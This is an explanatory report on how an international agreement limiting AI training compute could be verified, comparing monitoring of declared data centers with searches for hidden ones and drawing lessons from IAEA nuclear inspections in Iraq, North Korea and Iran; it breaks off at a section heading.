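# Monitoring declared data centers or searching for hidden ones: how to verify limits on AI computing

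## What an agreement on AI computing would have to check

Verification lets each party to an international agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have relied on inspectors, satellites and exchanges of data since the Cold War. In the last few years, researchers have worked out how similar methods might apply to artificial intelligence, in case governments agree to limit how powerful AI systems may become. Most of their proposals would limit computing, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the data centers that house the chips. Inspectors would have to check that the data centers a state reports are doing what the state says, and that the state has not left any out. Both jobs draw on the same staff and money. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991 checked the facilities that the government had declared, but they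 missed a weapons program that they would have had to search for undeclared facilities to find.

### Why the limits fall on chips

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy in minutes and carry out of a building on a drive. Computing requires chips, which are physical objects, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat this as the main reason to build controls around them. They add that chips designed for AI outperform other hardware by a wide margin, so a serious developer can hardly do without them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered whether inspectors could track something other than chips, but concluded that electricity has too many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find. The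 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, gives another reason in its *Summary* of a longer paper on verification. Chips reach the world through a narrow supply chain, which governments could guard more easily than they could watch every data center, many of which train no AI.

The usual target is training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through chips. The most capable models tend to have the largest training runs, so the amount of computing in a run is a rough guide to what the model can do. MIRI calls this measure useful but imperfect, and it becomes less reliable over time. Algorithms improve, so a training run of a given size yields a better model each year, and newer chips complete the same run faster. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement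 could maintain a fixed limit forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while the rest of the world prepares its defenses. They add that restricting chip manufacture, and perhaps some research on algorithms, could extend that period but would be costly.

### Units and scale

Two units recur in these proposals. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data, but it lets an inspector add up the capacity of different kinds of chips.

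Take a data center with 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so assume 40 percent of that. Over 90 days the site would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to overlook because it uses so much power. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips alone can draw 70 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that to about 140 megawatts, the average demand of more than 100,000 American homes.

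An agreement might have to set a much lower threshold. Baker and colleagues count computing as "large-scale" when it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, wherever the chips are, as long as one owner controls them. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP while drawing about 7 megawatts. They note that policymakers could instead set the threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the largest developers were already near that scale in early 2025. Inspectors looking for hidden sites would then be searching for a few enormous buildings, whereas a low threshold would have them searching for sites that could fit inside an ordinary industrial estate, or be spread across several if training works across scattered chips.

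### What a state declares

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing would file two kinds of declaration. The first would list which clusters of chips exist and who owns them, perhaps as a register of individual chips. (A cluster is a set of chips under one owner's control, and a data center is a building that may hold several clusters.) The second would describe how the chips were used, and would include the training code, the data, the finished model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and technical records such as how busy the chips were.

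States would be much more reluctant to declare how they use their computing than to list their data centers, because checking that use could expose a model's weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want declarations of use to pass through technology that lets a verifier run an agreed test and learn only the result. A list of data centers is less useful to a thief, though it could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

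Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration correct if what it declared is true, and complete if it declared everything it had to. Suppose a state lists ten data centers holding 400,000 chips, and inspectors visit all ten, count the chips, study the records and find no discrepancy. The declaration is correct, but if an eleventh data center exists, it is also incomplete, and even a perfect inspection of the other ten might not reveal it. Inspectors can check correctness by comparing what they find with the declared list, but they have no list of undeclared sites, so to check completeness they have to decide for themselves where to look and when they have looked enough.

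### Four claims

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material and adapted it to computing. They divide the task into four claims, and if all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place:

- **Declared uses are what the state says they are (1.A).** A data center reports that it spent the spring answering users' questions. The verifier checks that it did not spend the spring training a new model.
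- **Those uses obey the rules (1.B).** A developer might describe its work quite honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. Under a plain ceiling on training FLOP this step is short, since it comes down to comparing a total with a limit. It takes much longer if the agreement also requires tests of what a model can do.
- **Declared clusters have no unreported uses (2.A).** The reported work may be real and still account for only part of what the chips did.
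- **No undeclared clusters exist (2.B).** This covers separate hidden facilities, undeclared equipment inside known data centers, and collections of chips that one owner has spread over many places.

Inspectors can check some questions of completeness, as well as correctness, inside declared sites. Both 2.A and 2.B are questions of completeness, but an inspector can settle 2.A, and some of 2.B, in buildings that the state has already opened. The disagreement over priorities is about the remaining question, whether there are chips somewhere else.

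A state that means to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks. It will pick the one where it runs the least risk, so the chance that the whole system detects a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(P₁ₐ, P₁ᵦ, P₂ₐ, P₂ᵦ),

where the subscripts stand for 1.A, 1.B, 2.A and 2.B. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites and find 20 percent of hidden data centers. The cheat builds a hidden data center, and the inspectors catch it one time in five. Better cameras that raise the 95 to 99 do nothing to change that.

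Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. A hidden data center costs money and needs chips that nobody is counting. A state that cannot get those chips may accept a higher risk of being caught at a site it already runs, so strict monitoring there is still useful even when another check is weaker. A state could also break the limit by splitting unreported work between a declared site and a hidden one, keeping each part too small to count as large-scale. To guard against this, they suggest leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each separate check at, say, half the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

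### Where the effort can go

A verifying body can spend its budget in three main ways. Close monitoring means near-continuous coverage of declared sites by instruments, cameras and inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a version in which inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware. Close monitoring shows whether known clusters are doing only what their owners report, but not whether other clusters exist. Search means looking for undeclared sites, using intelligence, satellite images and a right to visit. It shows whether a particular suspected site holds AI chips, but inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places. A chip inventory tracks every chip from the factory to its present location. It shows whether the chips on record are where their owners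 say, but not what they are computing or how many others had gone missing before the count began.

Search and inventory both check claim 2.B. Search looks for a hidden building, while inventory looks for the gap that such a building would leave in the accounts. Each of the three approaches has advocates who would make it the center of an agreement. MIRI, for example, recommends tracking chips in preference to data centers. Some tools serve more than one purpose. A whistleblower, for instance, might report a false training record or a secret warehouse.

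### The politics in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI computing is in force. Governments are discussing AI more than before, but mostly not limits on computing. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to the same article,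 Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

Accounts of what the Shenzhen summit produced differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the boldest claim, but its headline phrase doesn't refer to anything inspectors could check. Bessent's description the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was more specific but did not concern the size of training runs. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved, which would complicate any scheme that required both countries to open their chip supply to a common count.

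Britain has the most ambitious timetable. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI as the aim of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that the public can trust AI to be a force for good. None of them includes a limit on computing, a count of chips or an inspection of data centers. The third comes closest, but it concerns developers who are already known.

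AI companies have gone further in discussing limits than in committing to them. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). That same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with outside evaluators inside AI companies and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Amodei still regards a halt or pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and wants coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Evaluators inside a company could see much of what it does with its chips, but they could not tell whether a rival state was running an undeclared data center.

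If governments agreed on a limit soon, much of the equipment for checking it would not be ready. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computing could not be verified with the means available when they wrote, but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research has advanced considerably, a determined state could get around monitoring devices and security features in chips. They expect whistleblower programs and interviews with staff to need little preparation. MIRI estimates that inspectors could also start counting chips by hand and installing cameras almost at once, if states let them into the buildings.

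## How Iraq hid a weapons program beside inspected facilities

In 1969 Iraq joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which obliged it not to build nuclear weapons. Like other members without such weapons, it accepted comprehensive safeguards, which required it to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that inspectors could check that none of it went toward a bomb. Through the 1980s inspectors visited a research center at Tuwaitha, a few kilometers south of Baghdad, and detected no violation. During the same years Iraq spent billions of dollars on a nuclear weapons program that had begun in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

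### What inspectors checked before 1991

Safeguards were a form of bookkeeping. A state told the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium each facility held, and reported whatever came in or went out. Inspectors compared those reports with the facility's own records, measured the material, and worked out whether any was missing:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock found.

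If a store opened the year with 30 kilograms of fuel, received 5 and shipped 3, it should hold 32. Inspectors who found only 27 would want to know where the other 5 had gone. Between visits, seals and cameras helped show whether anyone had moved the material. This accounting covers only material the state has declared.

The IAEA described the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. Highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, needs relatively little further work. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of this material. Natural uranium is less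 than 1 percent uranium-235 and would first need lengthy enrichment, so inspectors can check it about once a year.

Inspectors visited Iraq twice a year, in April and November, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations among former inspectors recorded for PNNL, an American government laboratory. At Tuwaitha, a center with hundreds of buildings, they had access to four places: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory for making fuel. Thorne (1992) estimated in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the inspected areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

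The standard agreement limited inspectors on routine visits to records and certain "strategic points" settled with the state in advance. The agency had to keep inspections to a minimum, and those of a reactor could take up no more than a sixth of one inspector's working year. States normally got between a day and a week of notice. They could turn down individual inspectors and ask for consultations if they thought the agency was concentrating unduly on particular facilities.

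### The special inspections that hardly anyone requested

On paper, the IAEA could go further by asking for a special inspection if it judged the information it had from a state inadequate. Such an inspection might include places outside the agreed list. The agency had to consult the state first and get its consent to the extra access. If the state refused, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, could declare the matter urgent and demand access.

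The IAEA had hardly ever used its power to demand special inspections, as Hirsch (2004) notes in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) attributes this to fear of confrontation, because demanding a special inspection publicly challenges a sovereign state. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who became a deputy leader of the inspections in Iraq, argues that the agency has in practice lost the right by not using it. The only exceptions Kelley lists, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, both came after the discoveries in Iraq.

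*Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) offers a different explanation. Governments assumed that a state that had signed the treaty would keep it, so they saw the IAEA's job as checking what states declared. Baute, who later led the agency's work on Iraq, blames this on the international community as a whole, not just the agency.

The two explanations are connected, because an agency that expects a country to be honest doesn't collect evidence of cheating, and without evidence it has no grounds for a confrontation. Evidence was available in the late 1980s, when Iraq was buying centrifuge parts across Europe, and Baute concedes that published sources alone would have shown Iraq's interest in enriching uranium. Some governments knew more. The IAEA was unaware that a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, but according to Kelley, the United States knew and bombed the plant on the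 third night of the 1991 war.

### What Iraq built

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear center that was about to start operating. Iraq responded by surrounding the center with an earth wall about 30 meters high. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq formally decided later that year to set up a secret program to enrich uranium.

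Much of the early work took place inside the wall at Tuwaitha. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, described finding a research area there that safeguards inspectors had never entered. In remarks quoted in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), he said that Iraq had done most of its clandestine development work in that area. Iraq could also use the inspected buildings for other work between the April and November visits. Iraqi chemists separated about five grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha from material they had irradiated in one of the two reactors on the inspectors' list. This was a tiny fraction of the amount needed for a bomb, but it shows that regular visits to a reactor did not reveal everything its operators did with it.

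Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter than the rest, so they curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. The yield is small, so a plant needs many machines, very large magnets and a great deal of electricity. The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and later abandoned the method for a more economical one. It suited Iraq because the science was in the open literature and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraqi engineers could also make much of the equipment themselves, and the work involved few of the foreign purchases that exposed the centrifuge program. In the PNNL conversations, Baute said that hardly anyone outside the core group in Iraq seemed to have known about the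 electromagnetic work.

The first production plant was at Tarmiya, about 60 kilometers north of Baghdad. In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build it and set a target of 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Late that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of the capital, and used only Iraqi builders. Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* calculates that the two plants together would have produced about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Output could have more than tripled if the plants had started with slightly enriched uranium.

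Neither plant was close to that when the war began. Iraq had installed a substantial part of the main equipment at Tarmiya, but none had been made for Ash Sharqat. Albright judged that Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and would not have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992, or before 1993 if it started from natural uranium. Under the rules of the time, a state did not have to tell the IAEA about a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iraq may therefore not yet have had to declare an empty plant such as Ash Sharqat.

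Iraq had other projects at earlier stages. At Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, a separate group had got a single modern centrifuge working with foreign help. By Dillon and Baute's figures, that machine would have needed about a century to produce a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. Iraq would have made the bombs at Al Atheer, a weapons development and production center still under construction in January 1991.

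The number of sites depends on what counts as one. The Washington Institute lists thirty places with nuclear activities, while Iraq had declared only one, Tuwaitha, as holding nuclear material. Thorne's map from early 1992, when inspectors were still making discoveries, names about twenty, including ore-processing plants, engineering works and test ranges for explosives. Some of those handled no nuclear material, and the old agreement did not require Iraq to declare them. The ratio of thirty to one therefore exaggerates how many sites Iraq illegally left out, but it gives a fair idea of how much of the program the inspectors never saw. Cost estimates differ even more. The Washington Institute puts the cost at $10–15 billion, and Dillon and Baute put it at over $3 billion. Dillon and Baute's figure deserves more weight because they led inspections and studied the program's records.

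### How inspectors uncovered the program

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out by the end of February 1991. On April 3, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare everything connected with nuclear weapons within fifteen days and let the IAEA destroy or remove it. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time, interview anyone, demand any document and use any technology. Baute called these "dream conditions" in the PNNL conversations and doubted that any treaty could provide them unless a country was again forced to accept them. Kelley compares the inspectors' powers to those the Allies held in Germany in 1945.

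Iraq first declared that it had nothing. When the IAEA objected that it already knew of some facilities, Iraq sent a second declaration on April 27. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from the agency's reports, this declaration covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the uranium plant at Al Qaim. The declaration left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and Rashdiya.

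The first team arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. It located most of the declared nuclear material fairly quickly, including reactor fuel that Iraqi staff had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. It could not determine what the other buildings had been for, because someone had removed the equipment, burned records, and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the remains. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. A veteran of the Manhattan Project recognized the layout from their photographs. One building would have housed the first stage of electromagnetic uranium enrichment, and a smaller one the second.

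By then other governments were passing on intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away as soon as the first team left. The discs were magnets for separating uranium. In late June a second team went to the military camp where the equipment had gone, and guards kept it out for three days. When the inspectors got in, the camp was empty. Three days later they arrived without warning at another camp, and guards again stopped them at the gate. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two more drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

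On July 7, under threat of further sanctions, Iraq admitted to the enrichment program. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but it still denied any plan to build weapons. Inspectors found evidence against this denial in September, when a team acting on a tip from a source inside Iraq searched two office buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi officials seized the first batch of documents and returned it some hours later with papers missing. But some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothes, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the weapons plant. The next day the team refused to give up what it had found in the second building, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the parking lot for days. Thorne dates Iraq's admission about Al Atheer to that October, but Baute says Iraq denied the site's purpose until 1995.

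Former inspectors disagree about how much sampling contributed. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths, which laboratories then searched for microscopic uranium particles. Baute ranks this among the most effective tools in nuclear verification, and recalled that traces at Tarmiya disproved the cover story that the site was a transformer factory. Kelley thinks sampling added little in Iraq and led to false accusations because samples became contaminated at the IAEA. The photographs had already exposed Tarmiya, so the traces there are better evidence that sampling can confirm a suspicion than that it can find a hidden plant.

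The search took 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days between May 1991 and July 1997, not counting routine monitoring, according to Iraq's own liaison office, the National Monitoring Directorate (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, 1997). Some of that work followed false leads. Teams looked for an underground reactor that nobody found, brought in a dam engineer to examine a suspicious dam, and sent French military divers into the Tigris to look for cooling pipes.

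Even so, important facts stayed hidden for four years. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq rushed to release information before he could, handing over more than half a million pages of documents. It then confirmed for the first time that its centrifuge work had been at Rashdiya, as inspectors had suspected.

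### The plan to use the declared fuel

The documents and interviews of 1995 also revealed a plan to build a bomb from inspected reactor fuel, without a hidden plant. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to use the highly enriched uranium in their research reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors had been counting twice a year. Scientists were to extract the uranium, enrich part of it further in a small set of fifty centrifuges, and finish a weapon within six months.

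The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have recovered about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium this way. That is more than Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat together would have produced in a year from natural uranium, and the material was already in the country. The bombing in January 1991 halted the work, which was already several months behind schedule. Albright thought that Iraq could not have finished a device before the summer of 1991, and that a missile warhead would have taken much longer. The British government's Iraq Inquiry later recorded that the IAEA had accounted for all the fuel after the war and removed it.

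Safeguards might not have caught the diversion in time. On the usual schedule, inspectors were due in November 1990 and then in April 1991. If Iraq had diverted the fuel just after the November visit, it would have had about five months before anyone counted the fuel again, close to the time it had allowed for the whole project. Monthly visits would have cut that time to a few weeks. They might not have stopped a government that had just annexed its neighbor and expected a war, but they would at least have given other countries time to react.

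In August 1990, Iraq's fastest route to a bomb was to use nuclear material it had declared. The hidden plants were the greater danger over the longer term because they could have supplied weapons year after year.

### How far the case applies

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check four claims about AI computing, three of which have a counterpart in Iraq. The enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat resemble hidden data centers (2.B). The plutonium work resembles unreported use of a declared cluster (2.A), and the crash program would have made Iraq's account of its reactor fuel false (1.A). Better measurements at the four inspected places might have exposed the plutonium work and the crash program.

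The secret buildings at Tuwaitha are harder to classify, because they were undeclared but stood on a site that inspectors visited twice a year. Richard Hooper, who took part in fifteen of the inspections, stressed in the PNNL conversations that every part of the weapons program had started at Tuwaitha, and he concluded that any reform of safeguards had to begin with undeclared work at places the agency already knew. The Additional Protocol of 1997 later gave inspectors the right to enter neighboring buildings. That right might have exposed the program in the mid-1980s, before Iraq had begun to build Tarmiya. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect a whole data center campus, not just the halls that the owner lists.

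The case is much weaker evidence that searching works. The inspectors succeeded with powers that, as Dillon and Baute put it, went far beyond anything "a state would voluntarily concede". They also had American intelligence to guide them, and Iraq had been defeated and needed sanctions lifted. The bombing helped too, because Iraq had to move its magnets out of buildings and around the desert, where satellites could see them. In peacetime the magnets would have stayed indoors. The case also doesn't show whether inspections lead states to hide violations. Iraq turned to secret enrichment just after Israel had destroyed a reactor that was to come under safeguards, so fear of another attack would explain the secrecy at least as well.

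Iraq is also only one case, and the world learned the full story because Iraq started a war and lost it. A better guide to what to expect from an AI agreement is the record of inspectors in states that had not been defeated and had agreed to the inspectors' rights.

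## What the Additional Protocol changed, and how hidden sites have been found since

In 1992, while its teams were still working in Iraq, the IAEA began changing how it inspected other countries. The changes led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states tell nuclear inspectors more and let them visit more places. The protocol remains the main legal tool for finding undeclared nuclear work, but the best-known hidden sites discovered since then were all in states that had not accepted it or had stopped applying it.

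### From Iraq to the 1997 text

The earliest reforms needed no new treaty. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections. The Board also asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. States adopted the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, one by one, and Iran did not adopt it until 2003.

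In 1993 the IAEA opened a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because staff had two years to report, in time for the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Staff separated the measures the agency already had the power to carry out from those that, by the IAEA's own account, needed new legal authority. The first group included taking environmental samples in places that inspectors already visited, and the board let those measures go ahead in 1995. Governments negotiated the new powers in a body called Committee 24. One volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers the committee's debates. The board approved the model protocol in May 1997. Australia became the first country to sign a protocol based on it that September, according to Rames of the agency's legal division.

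No state has to sign one, because governments have never agreed to make the protocol compulsory alongside comprehensive safeguards.

### A wider declaration

Under comprehensive safeguards alone, a state reports its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. A state with an Additional Protocol also reports much of the industry around them:

- research on making, enriching or reprocessing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material
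- factories that make certain equipment, including centrifuge parts and electromagnetic separators of the kind Iraq built
- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore
- exports of listed equipment and, if the agency asks, imports
- every building on a nuclear site, with a map and a description of its use
- government-approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes.

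Inspectors can check these reports against one another. If a firm in one country reports shipping centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no use for them, the agency can ask why. A state hiding a plant therefore has to keep more false statements consistent with one another and with other governments' reports. An AI agreement could similarly ask for declarations from server manufacturers and chip importers as well as data centers.

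### Where inspectors may go

The visits the protocol allows are called complementary access. The agency may not use them to routinely check the whole declaration, so it has to choose which places to visit. The conditions for a visit become stricter the further a place is from declared nuclear material.

| Place | Reason the agency needs | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
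| Any building on a declared nuclear site | None specific to the building; the aim is to make sure nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on the site for another visit | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants and stores of nuclear material outside such sites | The same | 24 hours | Look around, count and sample material, measure radiation |
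| Declared factories and laboratories elsewhere | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
| Any other place the agency names | A question or an inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the question |

The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the two-hour notice period can be shortened "in exceptional circumstances". Before visiting declared factories or places the state never listed, the agency normally has to put its question to the government and give it a chance to answer.

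The change at declared sites was the most direct response to Tuwaitha. An inspector on a routine visit to a reactor can now ask to see the workshop next door on two hours' notice, without giving a reason for suspecting it.

Away from those sites, inspectors depend mostly on environmental sampling. The protocol lets them sample at and around a place they have named. It also mentions wide-area sampling, in which they would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to look for a facility whose location they don't know. That would be much closer to a true search, but inspectors can't use it until the board approves the method and its procedures, which it has not done.

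A state can ask for managed access, meaning limits on what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a bomb. The limits must not prevent inspectors from answering their question. Under US Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, the bureau writes to the site's operator once the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, and a government advance team can come to help prepare. The operator and the team must quickly identify any export-controlled technology or national security information before the inspectors arrive.

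### Why this is not "anywhere, at any time"

The protocol gives inspectors much less access than they had in Iraq after 1991, when they could inspect almost anywhere at any time, though people often describe it as that broad a right. *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) explains the limits. To request access to a place that the state has not declared, the agency needs a question about the state's declaration, and at first it may only take samples there. If the state is "unable" to let inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighboring location or in some other way. Visits normally take place during working hours, and the state may send an escort.

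Chin and Lincy are partly right to conclude that a government could keep inspectors out of a military base without breaking the protocol. The protocol has no exemption for military bases, and a state that refuses entry still has to resolve the agency's question by other means. But the text doesn't specify who decides whether those means are good enough, so the state and the agency have to bargain.

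That bargaining can take much longer than 24 hours. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused, and in June the agency's board passed a resolution calling on it to cooperate. Crisis Group reported at the time that the two sides reached an agreement on August 26 and that inspectors took samples at one location soon afterward, with the other due in September. The delay lasted about seven months, even though Iran had agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to settle disputes over access within 24 days.

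Stronger inspection rights also have drawbacks. In a discussion that Chin and Lincy describe, former United Nations inspectors said unlimited access in Iraq had been inherently confrontational. They saw it as a temporary remedy for a state that had already deceived inspectors, and did not recommend it as a model for Iran.

### North Korea: a discrepancy at a declared laboratory

The best example of inspectors discovering hidden nuclear work by themselves comes from before the protocol. North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors then took samples from equipment in the laboratory at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, where North Korea said it had separated the plutonium.

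Plutonium carries a kind of clock. A small part of it is plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium from used fuel, so the clock starts at zero. After *t* years the ratio is

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

That gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given roughly the same date. Instead, they indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste should also have matched the plutonium that North Korea had handed over for inspection if both came from the same batch, but it did not.

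The inspectors now knew that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing or where it was. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where there was likely to be more evidence. Both looked like stores of nuclear waste, and North Korea had covered one of them with earth and planted trees on it. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production but put off the question of the waste, and inspectors never got into the two sites.

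The other special inspection of that period, in Romania in 1992, caused no such crisis because Romania's new government had invited it to expose the previous government's plutonium work. Special inspections have therefore worked when the government wanted them. When the IAEA used this power against an unwilling state, it confirmed that the state was hiding something but did not learn what it was.

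The case also shows that watching declared sites can help in the search for hidden ones, since careful measurements at a declared laboratory exposed a gap in the whole declaration. An inspector of AI computing might similarly find that a model in use at a declared data center was not trained on any of the state's declared clusters. The inspector would need measurements detailed enough to establish where the model came from, which a count of chips cannot provide.

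### Natanz: an opposition group's announcement

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear facilities at a press conference in Washington. One was under construction near the town of Natanz, and the group said it would make nuclear fuel. That December, Albright's research institute published commercial satellite images of the Natanz site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. By several accounts, Western intelligence services had already been watching the site, and some analysts suspect that one of them gave the group its information.

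IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and found over 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls that Iran intended for more than 50,000. Iran had not yet adopted modified Code 3.1, so building the site without reporting it was not in itself a violation.

The inspectors uncovered the violation elsewhere, at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had worked on centrifuges. Iran said that it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. The inspectors found this hard to believe and asked to take samples at the workshop. Iran put them off for months and renovated the building. When they took samples in August 2003, laboratories found particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had run centrifuges with uranium there. An outside tip had led the inspectors to the enrichment program, but their own sampling disproved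 Iran's account of it.

Renovating a site can hide past activity. Iran razed the buildings at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran and removed soil before inspectors came in 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material in their samples, and the IAEA was still asking questions about the site two decades later.

### Dair Alzour: photographs from inside

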